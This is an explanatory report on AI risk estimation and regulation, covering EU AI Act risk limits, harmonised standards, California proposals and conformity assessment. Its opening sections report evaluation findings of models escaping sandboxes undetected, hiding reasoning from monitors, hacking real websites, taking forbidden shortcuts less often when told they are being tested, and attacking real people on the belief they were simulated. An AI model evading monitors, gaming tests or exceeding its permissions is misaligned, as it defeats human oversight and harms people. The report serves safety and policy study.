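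Multiplying the probability that a model is misaligned by the share of harm that monitoring misses can understate the risk. Say there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and monitoring misses 10% of the harm an average misaligned model would cause. Multiplying gives 1%. But a model that hid its misalignment from every test before release is probably also good at hiding from monitors. If monitoring would miss all the harm from such a model, the answer is 10%. The blogger thezvi (2026) similarly argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if widespread misalignment exists, staff have failed to detect it, so they have probably failed to prevent its effects as well.

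Anthropic raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to thezvi, models under test had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and Anthropic noticed only in a later review. The delay counts against a safety argument that relies on staff noticing such problems. thezvi would call the risk "medium" but points out that nobody has strictly defined these words, so it's hard to tell how far apart the two ratings are.

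More recent tests make Claim 1 harder to defend for newer models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press report on the findings, describes two of the experiments. In one, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take such a student six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would not see any of this work.

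In the other experiment, AISI told models to break out of a sandbox, a closed testing environment, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. AISI had turned off the model's safeguards. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

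### Tests that stop discriminating

Once every new model scores close to 100% on a capability test, the test can't support an inability argument or distinguish a slightly better model from a much better one.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the model had maxed out most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "<50% chance", so the survey could not distinguish staff who thought the chance was zero from those who thought it was 49%.

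Five of the 16 respondents initially gave higher answers. After contacting them, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, although one had never directly answered that question. METR worried that such follow-ups could push staff towards reassuring answers, but saw no sign of strong pressure in this case. Staff could also see from the survey's title and introduction that it was meant to help rule the capability in or out.

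METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to show it. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without a credible report that the model was automating a field of research. It recommended a larger survey with an option such as "<1% chance". By August, Anthropic also had a harder test, which uses problems from its own past research. According to thezvi, Anthropic's best internal model diagnosed 62.8% of them, below the 85% that Anthropic thinks would indicate a model able to replace its research staff.

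### Weak elicitation

Poor elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, and a developer preparing for launch has little incentive to spend longer on tests that could make its product look more dangerous. METR was especially sceptical that staff could judge the limits of a model they had barely used. Customers have months to find better ways of using it. Stelling and colleagues point out that better supporting software can make new safeguards necessary even if the model's own capabilities stay the same. A test result at release is therefore a minimum estimate of what people will eventually get the model to do.

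### Models that recognise tests

Bengio and colleagues warned in February 2026 that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. By December, AISI had found that in 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model can consider that it may be being tested and still behave as it would anywhere else, so it is more important to know whether recognising a test changes what it does. Using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, Anthropic linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this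 awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

A small experiment suggests that a model can cheat much less when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into taking a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative. If the result holds more widely, a test that is easy to recognise could understate cheating by a factor of about five.

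Models also make the opposite mistake of treating real people as part of a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation by AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people uninvolved in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

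Good behaviour in tests deserves less weight than it used to. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous tendency, and safe models always pass the test. If the test catches 90% of dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance of danger from 10% to about 1%. If dangerous models recognise the test and the catch rate drops to 20%, a pass lowers it only to about 8%. A pass is now weak grounds for approving a model, though a regulator can still reject one that fails.

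### Whether numbers help a regulator

The EU's Code of Practice allows risk estimates in words or numbers. Murray and colleagues prefer numbers because experts can then see exactly where they disagree. If two experts rate a risk "low", one may mean 2 deaths a year and the other 200. Published figures also make it easier to see which missing measurement would reduce the uncertainty most. Murray and colleagues note that nuclear power and aviation moved from verbal to numerical assessment over time, and hope AI will do the same.

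The comparison with those industries has limits. Stelling and colleagues observe that traditional high-risk industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents, whereas an AI catastrophe might leave little chance to learn. Many of the inputs to an AI risk model are expert guesses, and running them through a simulation can make them look like measurements. thezvi accepts that Anthropic's formula is true by definition but doubts that anyone knows how to add up the harms in it.

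Developers can also easily adjust numerical estimates. If the coding assistant's developer wanted to report less than one extra death a year, it could assume that its safeguards stop 96% of the increase instead of 90%, which would lower the estimate to 0.8 deaths. An official would struggle to prove that 96% was wrong. The developer could just as easily rate the risk "low", but with a number, the official can at least see the assumption behind it.

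Numerical risk estimates are most useful when a regulator compares options, because the least certain inputs cancel out. If safeguards stop 99% of the increase in risk instead of 90%, extra deaths fall by nine-tenths, whether the baseline is one attack a century or one a decade. Estimates are much less useful when a regulator compares a single figure with a fixed limit on deaths. In the simulation above, a limit of 10 extra deaths a year would fall between the median and the higher average, so the developer would pass if it reported the median and fail if it reported the average. A regulator that asks for numbers should therefore require the full range, the source of each input, and the calculation, so that its staff can rerun it with different assumptions.

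## Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Somebody has to decide whether an estimated two extra deaths a year is too many for the developer to release the coding assistant. Under the EU's rules, the developer decides this for its own product. Regulators of aircraft and British workplaces set numerical limits themselves, and in November 2026 California's governor released proposals for the state to set safety standards for AI.

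### Objective criteria without a level

CEN/CENELEC's draft standard for high-risk AI systems, *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, requires providers to have objective criteria for accepting a risk but sets no acceptable level. Criteria are objective, in the ordinary sense, if someone else could apply them and reach the same answer. This stops a provider from making up a new reason to accept each hazard, but the provider can still set the limit at any level.

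Suppose a competitor sells an identical CV-screening tool and uses the same scales as the vendor in the earlier example. The competitor accepts any hazard that scores 12 or below, compared with the vendor's limit of 9, and allows 150 people a year to be wrongly rejected, compared with the vendor's 25. The preference for men and the apprenticeship problem both score 12 before any controls, so the competitor can leave them alone under its criteria. It only has to address the penalty for career gaps, and the first fix brings that score down to 12. Both companies have objective criteria, but the competitor's tool wrongly rejects 142 people a year and the vendor's rejects 20.

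The competitor would still have a legal problem, because Article 9 of the AI Act separately requires providers to reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", and retraining the tool was clearly feasible. So how strictly authorities interpret that phrase matters more than the limit in the competitor's file.

### Risk tiers and safety margins

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models is more specific about the form of the criteria. For each of the four compulsory risks, such as cyber offence, the developer must define measurable tiers of model capability in advance, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The developer chooses where to set the tiers but must explain why using them keeps the risk acceptable.

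For the coding assistant, the developer might use a test in which the model attacks a copy of a hospital's network:

| Tier | Share of attack steps the model completes unaided | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 20% | Release |
| 2 | 20% to 50% | Release with monitoring and filters |
| 3 | Over 50% | No public release |

The assistant completes 42% of the steps, which puts it in tier 2. But the developer must add a safety margin, because the test may have missed some of the model's ability, the model may improve after release, and attackers may get around the safeguards. If the developer's models have typically gained 10 points within six months from better tools, it could treat any score above 40% as tier 3, and would then have to hold the assistant back.

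A rival that starts tier 3 at 60% and uses the same margin could release the same model. The Code has no figure that rules out either threshold and doesn't fix the size of the margin. Under its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), developers should use at least state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk. This helps the AI Office challenge a poor test, but it is less useful against a good test with a lenient threshold.

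Written tiers would still be an improvement, because when the Code came out in July 2025, CSET reported that companies' acceptable risk thresholds appeared to be "almost universally undefined".

The Code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models also lets a developer reuse an earlier judgement. If the reference model was on sale before the Code existed, perhaps nobody has ever compared its risk with a stated limit, so "acceptable" may mean little more than no worse than what people already use.

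Small differences can add up, too. Suppose a benchmark can't distinguish scores less than 2 points apart, and each new version of a model is compared with the last and scores 1.5 points higher. No single comparison reveals an increase, but after ten releases the score has risen by 15 points. Comparing every version with the original would reveal the change. EU railway law also allows comparison with a similar existing system, but only if that system has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval.

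### Where the state sets the number

European guidance for large aircraft allows each kind of catastrophic system failure an average probability of at most one in a billion (10^-9) per flight hour. Less severe failures may be more frequent, up to 10^-7 for hazardous failures and 10^-5 for major ones.

The billion comes from a short calculation. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance among them:

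10^-7 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour for each failure

No manufacturer could confirm a failure rate of one in a billion hours by flying, because it would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years, to be 95% confident. Engineers instead measure how often parts fail and combine the results. For example, two independent pumps that each fail once in 32,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

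Aviation regulators don't use this arithmetic for software errors, because nobody can reliably estimate how many remain after testing. Manufacturers instead follow development procedures that get stricter as the consequences of failure get worse. So aviation also relies on process rules for software, the part of an aircraft that most resembles an AI system.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, set out its limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. It considers a yearly risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable for both groups. Between these limits, a company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adopting every safety measure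 unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's guideline for large accidents is that a single industrial activity should not have more than a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of killing 50 or more people at once.

The coding assistant would meet one of these limits and exceed another. In the earlier estimate, it adds 0.002 successful biological attacks a year after safeguards, each of which kills 1,000 people. Averaged over 8 billion people, each person's yearly risk of death is 1 in 4 billion, far below HSE's limit of one in a million. But the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 in 500, ten times the guideline for large accidents. HSE wrote that guideline for sites such as chemical plants, so it doesn't apply directly to software that people use worldwide. The estimate is also too uncertain to use for enforcement. If the baseline rate and the model's effect on it could each be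 wrong by a factor of ten, as before, the 90% range for the yearly chance of a disaster is about 1 in 13,000 to 1 in 19.

Numerical limits work in these industries because officials can count crashes and deaths with little dispute over what qualifies. Airlines fly tens of millions of hours a year, so a badly wrong estimate eventually shows up in the accident record. Mechanical parts fail at fairly steady rates, and engineers can keep the failures largely independent. The limits also had some public backing. HSE published the first version of its limits in 1988, after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended that it do so.

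AI catastrophes meet almost none of these conditions. They have no long record, attackers adapt to safeguards, and every copy of a model can fail in the same way at once.

Hiring errors are easier to count, and in 1978 US federal agencies set a numerical limit for hiring. Under the four-fifths rule, they generally treated a selection process as suspect if one group's success rate was below 80% of the most successful group's. Such a limit is easy to check but may be far too loose. Suppose the ranking tool shows a recruiter 99% of qualified men and 95% of qualified women. The ratio is 96%, so the tool passes, although the recruiter never sees 100 of the 2,000 qualified women.

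### "As far as possible"

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, call this unworkable because a provider can always add another safeguard and the phrase sets no stopping point.

The evidence comes from medical devices. EU device law also requires reducing risk "as far as possible", but it defines this as reducing risk without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. The AI proposal omitted that definition. In 2010 the Commission also objected when the device standard equated the phrase with "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and the committee behind the standard later clarified that economic considerations could not be taken into account in Europe. The bodies that certify devices then reported uncertainty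 about when manufacturers should stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to keep their cost calculations in a separate document.

In practice, companies stopped at the "state of the art", which in devices seems to mean current good practice in the industry. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that large technology companies could then set the limit for AI, and that those companies respond to competition. In 2023 Google announced it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it would accept, to keep up with OpenAI.

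They prefer a test of reasonableness, which courts already use in negligence cases. It weighs the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of a precaution and its effect on the product's usefulness. A speed limit of five kilometres an hour would save lives but make cars nearly useless. The test can also rule out selling a product whose dangers outweigh its benefits even with every available safeguard.

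To see how the tests differ, suppose the CV-screening vendor could make two further design changes. Monthly retraining would cost €60,000 a year and save 10 of the 15 interviews that qualified women still lose. A second, independently built model that checks every rejection would cost €400,000 and save 2 more. The vendor values each interview at €3,000, so the benefit is €30,000 for retraining and €6,000 for the second model.

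- **Plain cost-benefit analysis** rejects both changes.
- **ALARP**, if the regulator treats three times the benefit as grossly disproportionate, requires the retraining (€60,000 is less than €90,000) but not the second model (€400,000 is far more than €18,000).
- **"As far as possible"**, with no regard to cost, requires both, plus anything else that would help.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggest ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") as a compromise because it favours safety when costs and benefits are close. EU law can accommodate such a test. In 2007 the EU's Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's complaint that Britain's "reasonably practicable" qualification breached European workplace safety rules.

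The European Parliament's 2023 amendments were closer to what they wanted, but only part of that text survived:

| | Commission's proposal, 2021 | Parliament's amendments, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining risk must be | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
| Design must reduce risk | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" | "as far as technically feasible" |
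| Provider weighs safeguards against the system's benefits | No | Yes | No |
| Provider involves outside experts and stakeholders | No | When relevant | When relevant, but only in the preamble |

The final Act also kept the member states' limit to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce, and it requires "appropriate and targeted" measures. Neither provision mentions cost. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had warned that "as far as technically feasible" would be practicable only if authorities read it together with Parliament's other references to reasonableness, and legislators then removed several of those references. Read literally, the final text requires the vendor to make both design changes, since both are feasible.

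Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, interprets the Act as a version of ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Banned systems correspond to intolerable risks, minimal-risk systems to broadly acceptable ones, and high-risk systems to the risks in between, which providers reduce until further effort would be grossly disproportionate. That would be a sensible way to apply Article 9, but the gross-disproportion test is Teichmann's addition. Teichmann expects standards bodies and regulators to work out acceptable levels of risk over time, whereas the draft standard leaves that task to providers.

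### Rights and other things that a risk score leaves out

Pricing an interview at €3,000 makes two objections to cost-benefit analysis obvious. A woman's right to equal treatment doesn't depend on how much it costs a software company to respect it, and the company doing the analysis saves money by setting the price low. EU law supports the first objection, since the Court of Justice held in 1998 that an employer can't justify sex discrimination solely because avoiding it would cost more. A vendor that skipped retraining to save money might therefore be selling a tool that its customers couldn't lawfully use.

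Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledge that companies have an interest in resolving doubts cheaply and that engineers have no obvious standing to weigh other people's rights. They want regulators to guide these judgements and affected groups to take part in them. But they point out that a safeguard can also harm the public. Suppose recruiters working without the tool wrongly reject 8% of the 2,000 qualified women, or 160 a year. A requirement so expensive that it keeps the tool off the market would spare the 15 women whom the tool rejects, but recruiters would wrongly reject 160 others.

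The two sides are partly talking about different errors. Article 9 does not distinguish between errors that treat one group worse than another and random errors that affect everyone equally. A law could forbid vendors from citing cost as a reason not to fix the first kind, but still let them stop spending on the second.

In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the law professor Margot Kaminski argues more broadly that regulators who rely on risk management tend to fix a technology so that people can use it, and rarely ask whether people should use it at all. Risk regulation also works best on harms that people can quantify, can present political choices as technical ones, and does little for people who have already been harmed. If the CV-screening tool rejects an accountant who took a year off for cancer treatment, the risk file may help the next applicant, but it won't compensate the accountant.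 A successful lawsuit would, and it would make the vendor pay an amount that reflects the damage. Risk management rules usually lack this form of feedback.

The AI Act partly answers the first criticism by banning some uses regardless of their safeguards. The competitor's limit of 12 determines whether 100 women a year get an interview, so it is a good example of a political choice that looks like an engineering parameter.

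### California's proposals

California's SB 53 lets each large developer define its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report Governor Newsom released on 18 November 2026, recommends moving some of the power to set them to the state. California's Government Operations Agency wrote the report after consulting four outside experts and the state's emergency services office.

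*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the main recommendations, under which California, rather than AI companies, would set baseline standards for all AI developers. Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Developers would need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

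The shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a reprint of a CalMatters story. Developers of large systems would have to show in advance that they can shut those systems down. They would also disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The state would need that information to enforce a cap.

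Rob Reich, a Stanford professor and one of the four experts, complained that a frontier developer's cafeteria gets more oversight than its models (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, and said that companies "do not get to grade their own safety". In January, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed an earlier measure that would have gone further by establishing an independent California AI Safety Commission with authority over frontier AI companies.

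On 7 December, legislators introduced bills based on the report. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes two of them. AB 1 would toughen SB 53, lower its computation threshold to 10^25 operations, and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. SB 27 would limit the share of computing power that a developer can use for AI research and development, set minimum spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models for AI research. The government would adjust the limits over time. Mowshowitz, a blogger, endorses both bills but expects serious objections to SB 27. He would not have endorsed a similar bill a year earlier, for fear that it would be implemented poorly or too aggressively.

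SB 27 limits computing power and spending, in the hope that these track the danger, whereas aviation limits specify a probability of disaster. Officials can enforce SB 27's limits because they can measure both quantities, but the limits have the same weakness as the thresholds that decide which models the law covers. If developers learn to automate research with less computing power, the same cap will permit more automated research.

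### Should the state or the developer set the limit?

A developer that sets its own risk limit decides how much danger to impose on people who never agreed to it and may get nothing in return. Competitors can influence that decision, as Google's recalibration shows. The Commission has described judging an acceptable level of risk as "an eminently political responsibility" in guidance that Fraser and Bello y Villarino quote.

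The state also has reason to set limits because risk adds up across developers. If ten developers each keep the yearly chance of a disaster from their model at 1 in 5,000, the combined chance is about 1 in 500. Each developer can truthfully report that it met its limit, but none controls the total. Aviation regulators dealt with a similar problem by dividing one risk allowance among 100 possible failures. For AI, only a body with authority over every developer could divide a total allowance among them.

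Developers, on the other hand, know far more about their models than the government does, and a government that fixes a number too early may be stuck with a bad one. A limit on deaths would need the kind of evidence that, according to *Trust but Verify*, SB 53 is meant to generate. Where nobody can measure a risk to within a factor of ten, a strict numerical limit mostly rewards the company with the most optimistic assumptions. A state limit can also become a target, because a developer that could cheaply make its model ten times safer than the law requires has less reason to try if meeting the limit protects it from blame. No single number would suit products as different as hiring software, lifts and credit scoring.

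These arguments mainly support letting developers decide how to measure a risk. They are much weaker as a case for letting developers decide how much risk the public should bear, since knowing how a model works doesn't give anyone special insight into that. For errors that officials can count, such as a gap between a hiring tool's results for men and women, the state could set limits now and tighten them as tools improve. China already sets numerical pass marks for some tests of AI systems.

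For catastrophic risks, a limit on capabilities is more practical than a limit on deaths. A regulator could, for example, bar companies from publicly releasing a model that completes more than half of a realistic attack on a hospital, and let developers propose how to test for this. The AI Office could start by comparing companies' tiers and challenging the most permissive ones, since every company that signed the safety chapter must send it an unredacted framework.

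## How developers prove compliance: standards, self-assessment and outside auditors

A strict limit on risk is only useful if someone can tell whether the company met it. The vendor of the CV-screening tool claims the tool wrongly denies an interview to at most 20 people a year, and the coding assistant's developer claims its safeguards stop 90% of the added danger. An official could test both claims directly but wouldn't have time to do this for every product. The law therefore accepts indirect evidence. A company can follow a recognised standard, check its own work and sign a declaration, or hire an outsider to check it.

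### How a standard acquires legal force

Since 1985, EU product laws have set broad requirements and left the technical detail to private standards bodies. A standard that these bodies write at the European Commission's request, to support a particular law, is called a harmonised standard. The Commission described the procedure for AI in a reply to the European Ombudsman. EN 18286, on quality management, is the first standard to complete that procedure for the AI Act.

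1. **Request.** The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, before the Act was law, and amended the request in 2025 to match the final text.
2. **Drafting.** A joint committee of the two bodies, called JTC 21, writes the standards. Commission officials attend its meetings to explain the law, but they have no vote and don't draft.
3. **Enquiry and vote.** National standards bodies comment on the draft and vote. EN 18286 failed at its first attempt, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation publishes. When the enquiry closed in January 2026, the draft had drawn 1,288 comments and missed both the required number of countries and the required share of population. The committee revised it, a second vote closed in June, and CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard in July.
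4. **Assessment and citation.** The Commission checks the standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert (2026) dates the legal effect of EN 18286 to 14 October 2026, after the Journal published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. That was almost three and a half years after the first request.

Citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means an official must accept that a vendor following the standard meets the requirements it covers, unless there is proof otherwise. Vendors can comply in another way, but they then have to show an official how their own procedures meet each part of the law. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a cited standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

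EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. This is the set of procedures and responsibilities that gets a company to carry out its legal duties every time. One of those duties is the risk management process in Article 9, which deals with the dangers of a particular product. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" here means compliance with the Act, which surprises people who expect it to mean a good product.

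Suppose an engineer at the vendor wants the tool to read cover letters as well as CVs. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft sent out for enquiry, has clauses on changes to AI systems, testing, suppliers, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. With such a system in place, a named person would decide whether the change needs a new assessment, and the engineer couldn't release it until someone had repeated the bias tests and updated the risk file.

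None of this sets a target error rate for the vendor. Separate standards for risk management, bias, data quality and accuracy were all still in preparation in 2026, so the vendor can follow a cited standard for how it runs its company but not yet for how fairly its tool treats applicants.

### Does the presumption reach Article 17?

It isn't clear that EN 18286 creates a presumption of conformity. The presumption comes from Article 40 of the Act, and the European Commission described it in the 2025 request as covering the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which set out what a high-risk system must be like. EN 18286 addresses Article 17, which is outside that range because it regulates how the provider runs its business.

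The Commission evidently believes that a standard can cover Article 17. It asked for one, considered whether an existing international standard could provide the presumption of conformity for that article, and then cited EN 18286. But the checklist it uses to assess standards was made for products. One criterion is that requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. The draft of EN 18286 has a clause on competence and another on resources.

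On the narrow reading of Article 40, following EN 18286 is good evidence of compliance, much like following the Code of Practice, but it doesn't shift the burden of proof. The vendor would still have to prove in court that its procedures were adequate, though this would rarely matter in everyday supervision because a national authority is unlikely to challenge procedures that follow a standard the Commission has just endorsed. Smith, writing before the citation, said only that the standard would "hopefully" confer the presumption. The narrow reading fits the wording better, and legislators could remove the doubt by mentioning Article 17 in Article 40.

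### Who writes the standards

National standards bodies appoint most of JTC 21's experts, who come from companies, consultancies, universities, public authorities and civil society. Outsiders can't find out who employs them. The committee's online platform lists only the body that appointed each expert, and under a code of conduct, participants should not reveal one another's affiliations without consent when they pass on what they heard.

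Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about this in July 2025. It argued that large technology companies dominate the committee and that the Commission should publish the experts' affiliations, the clients of any consultants, and the minutes. Its legal argument starts from a 2016 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In 2024 the court added that the public has an overriding interest in seeing them (Euronews, 2024) and overturned a Commission decision to withhold some standards from two non-profit groups.

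The Commission replied that the rulings don't apply to drafts and minutes, because a standard becomes part of EU law only once it is cited, and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. But outsiders would then gain access only after the important choices have been made. They can comment during the public enquiry, though the committee has already agreed on a text by then.

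The Commission addressed the question of balance by citing a 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. According to ETUC's newsletter, 146 of the 195 eligible participants responded. They may not be representative. More than half of 146 could be as few as 74 people, or 38% of the 195. If most of those who didn't respond work for companies, industry could still have a majority. The "independents" could also include consultants with industry clients.

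Unions are held back more by a lack of votes and money than by a lack of seats. ETUC leads the committee's group on inclusiveness, and Small Business Standards leads the working group that wrote the quality and risk management standards. But countries cast the votes, and organisations such as ETUC can only comment. The EU gives ETUC an average of €366,000 a year for all its work on standards, and the Commission accepts that long procedures and high costs make it hard for such groups to take part. They can still have influence. ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, helped write EN 18286 and welcomed the result in comments published in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

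The Commission is right that companies know the technology and will be the main users of the standards. That is a good reason to involve them when the committee decides how to measure an error rate, but a weaker reason to keep their identities secret, particularly when the committee also deals with interference in people's fundamental rights.

The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the case record accompanying the European Commission's reply. But two days later, the Ombudsman announced that it had asked the Commission to be more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission had proposed its own reforms in October to speed up standard-setting and give smaller companies more representation (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve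 EU competitiveness*, 2026).

### Why an ISO certificate isn't enough in Europe

Many companies already had a management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and IEC published in December 2023. A company that follows it writes an AI policy, assesses its risks, chooses controls from a list, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An outside certifier can then issue a certificate, which helps reassure customers.

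The Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001 against Article 17 and ruled it unsuitable because the two have different objectives and ideas of risk. ISO/IEC 42001, like ISO 31000, centres risk on the organisation's own objectives, although it also requires a company to consider how its systems affect individuals and society. The vendor could therefore hold a valid certificate while treating the loss of its largest customer as a more serious risk than an applicant losing an interview.

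Smith adds that a harmonised standard can't let providers make arbitrary decisions, such as picking whichever controls they like from a list. CEN and CENELEC have also been considering whether to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, but they don't intend it to be harmonised, according to ETUC's newsletter. Only a citation in the Official Journal gives a standard legal effect under the Act, so a buyer can't rely on the letters "EN" in front of its number.

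EN 18286 includes a table that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a vendor certified to the ISO standard can still keep much of what it has for training staff, controlling documents and running internal audits, and add the parts on legal duties and harm to people.

### The NIST framework and credit under US state law

In the United States, the usual starting point is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, first published in 2023. It is voluntary and has four functions:

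- **Govern:** decide who is responsible for AI risk, and give them authority and training. This function supports the other three.
- **Map:** describe the system's purpose, its setting and the people it affects, and identify what could go wrong.
- **Measure:** test and track the risks, with numbers where possible.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to deal with first, act on them, and plan for incidents.

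The CV-screening vendor would discover during mapping that employers might use the tool for apprenticeships, find the 5% error rate for qualified women during measuring, and retrain the tool during managing. NIST doesn't set a tolerable level of risk or a pass mark, and it doesn't certify anyone, so two companies can truthfully claim to follow the framework after doing very different amounts of work.

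Some states give companies legal protection for using NIST's AI risk management framework. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, protects a company that discovers its own violation through certain means, including an internal review if the company substantially complies with NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI or another recognised framework. Following the framework is not a defence by itself if someone else discovers the violation.

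The AI Act that Colorado's governor signed in 2024 required organisations that use high-risk systems to run a risk management programme, and named the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks for judging whether the programme was reasonable. A company that found and fixed a violation could also defend itself by showing that it otherwise followed a recognised framework. But legislators postponed the law in 2025 to give themselves time to revise it, so the 2024 text is a poor guide to what companies must do now.

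Under Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, a state agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as substantially equivalent to the state's requirements. A developer that complies with the federal version then counts as complying with the state's.

These laws reward a company for following a framework that leaves most decisions to the company. This is reasonable if the aim is to encourage companies to look for problems, but it gives much less assurance that they found them, because "substantially complies" means little when the framework sets no pass mark.

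### When the provider certifies itself

Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, the provider must complete a conformity assessment. Smith explains that for most of these systems, the provider does the assessment itself. It checks that its quality management system meets Article 17, that its technical documentation shows the system meets the Act's requirements, and that it designed and monitors the system as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles.

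Other systems need a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to check products. Article 43 of the Act divides them as follows:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring, education and the other listed uses apart from biometrics | The provider |
| Biometrics, such as identifying faces in a crowd, if the provider fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
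| Biometrics, if such standards don't exist or the provider applied only part of them | A notified body |
| AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever must check the product under its own safety law, normally an outside body |

A notified body examines the company's quality management system and technical documentation, checks periodically that the company still follows its procedures, and assesses any proposed changes to those procedures. For biometrics, following harmonised standards can replace this outside check. If the remaining standards are missing when the duties begin in December 2027, every provider of a new biometric system will need a notified body. Member states may not have enough of them, since the European Union cited delays in setting up national assessment arrangements as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

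Nobody outside the vendor has to check the CV-screening tool before employers start using it. The Act's preamble defends self-assessment as a starting point because product certifiers have little experience with the risks AI poses outside traditional products. Their inexperience is a reasonable concern, but it doesn't make the vendor a better judge of its own work. A vendor that overlooked age discrimination when writing its risk file will probably overlook it again when assessing that file.

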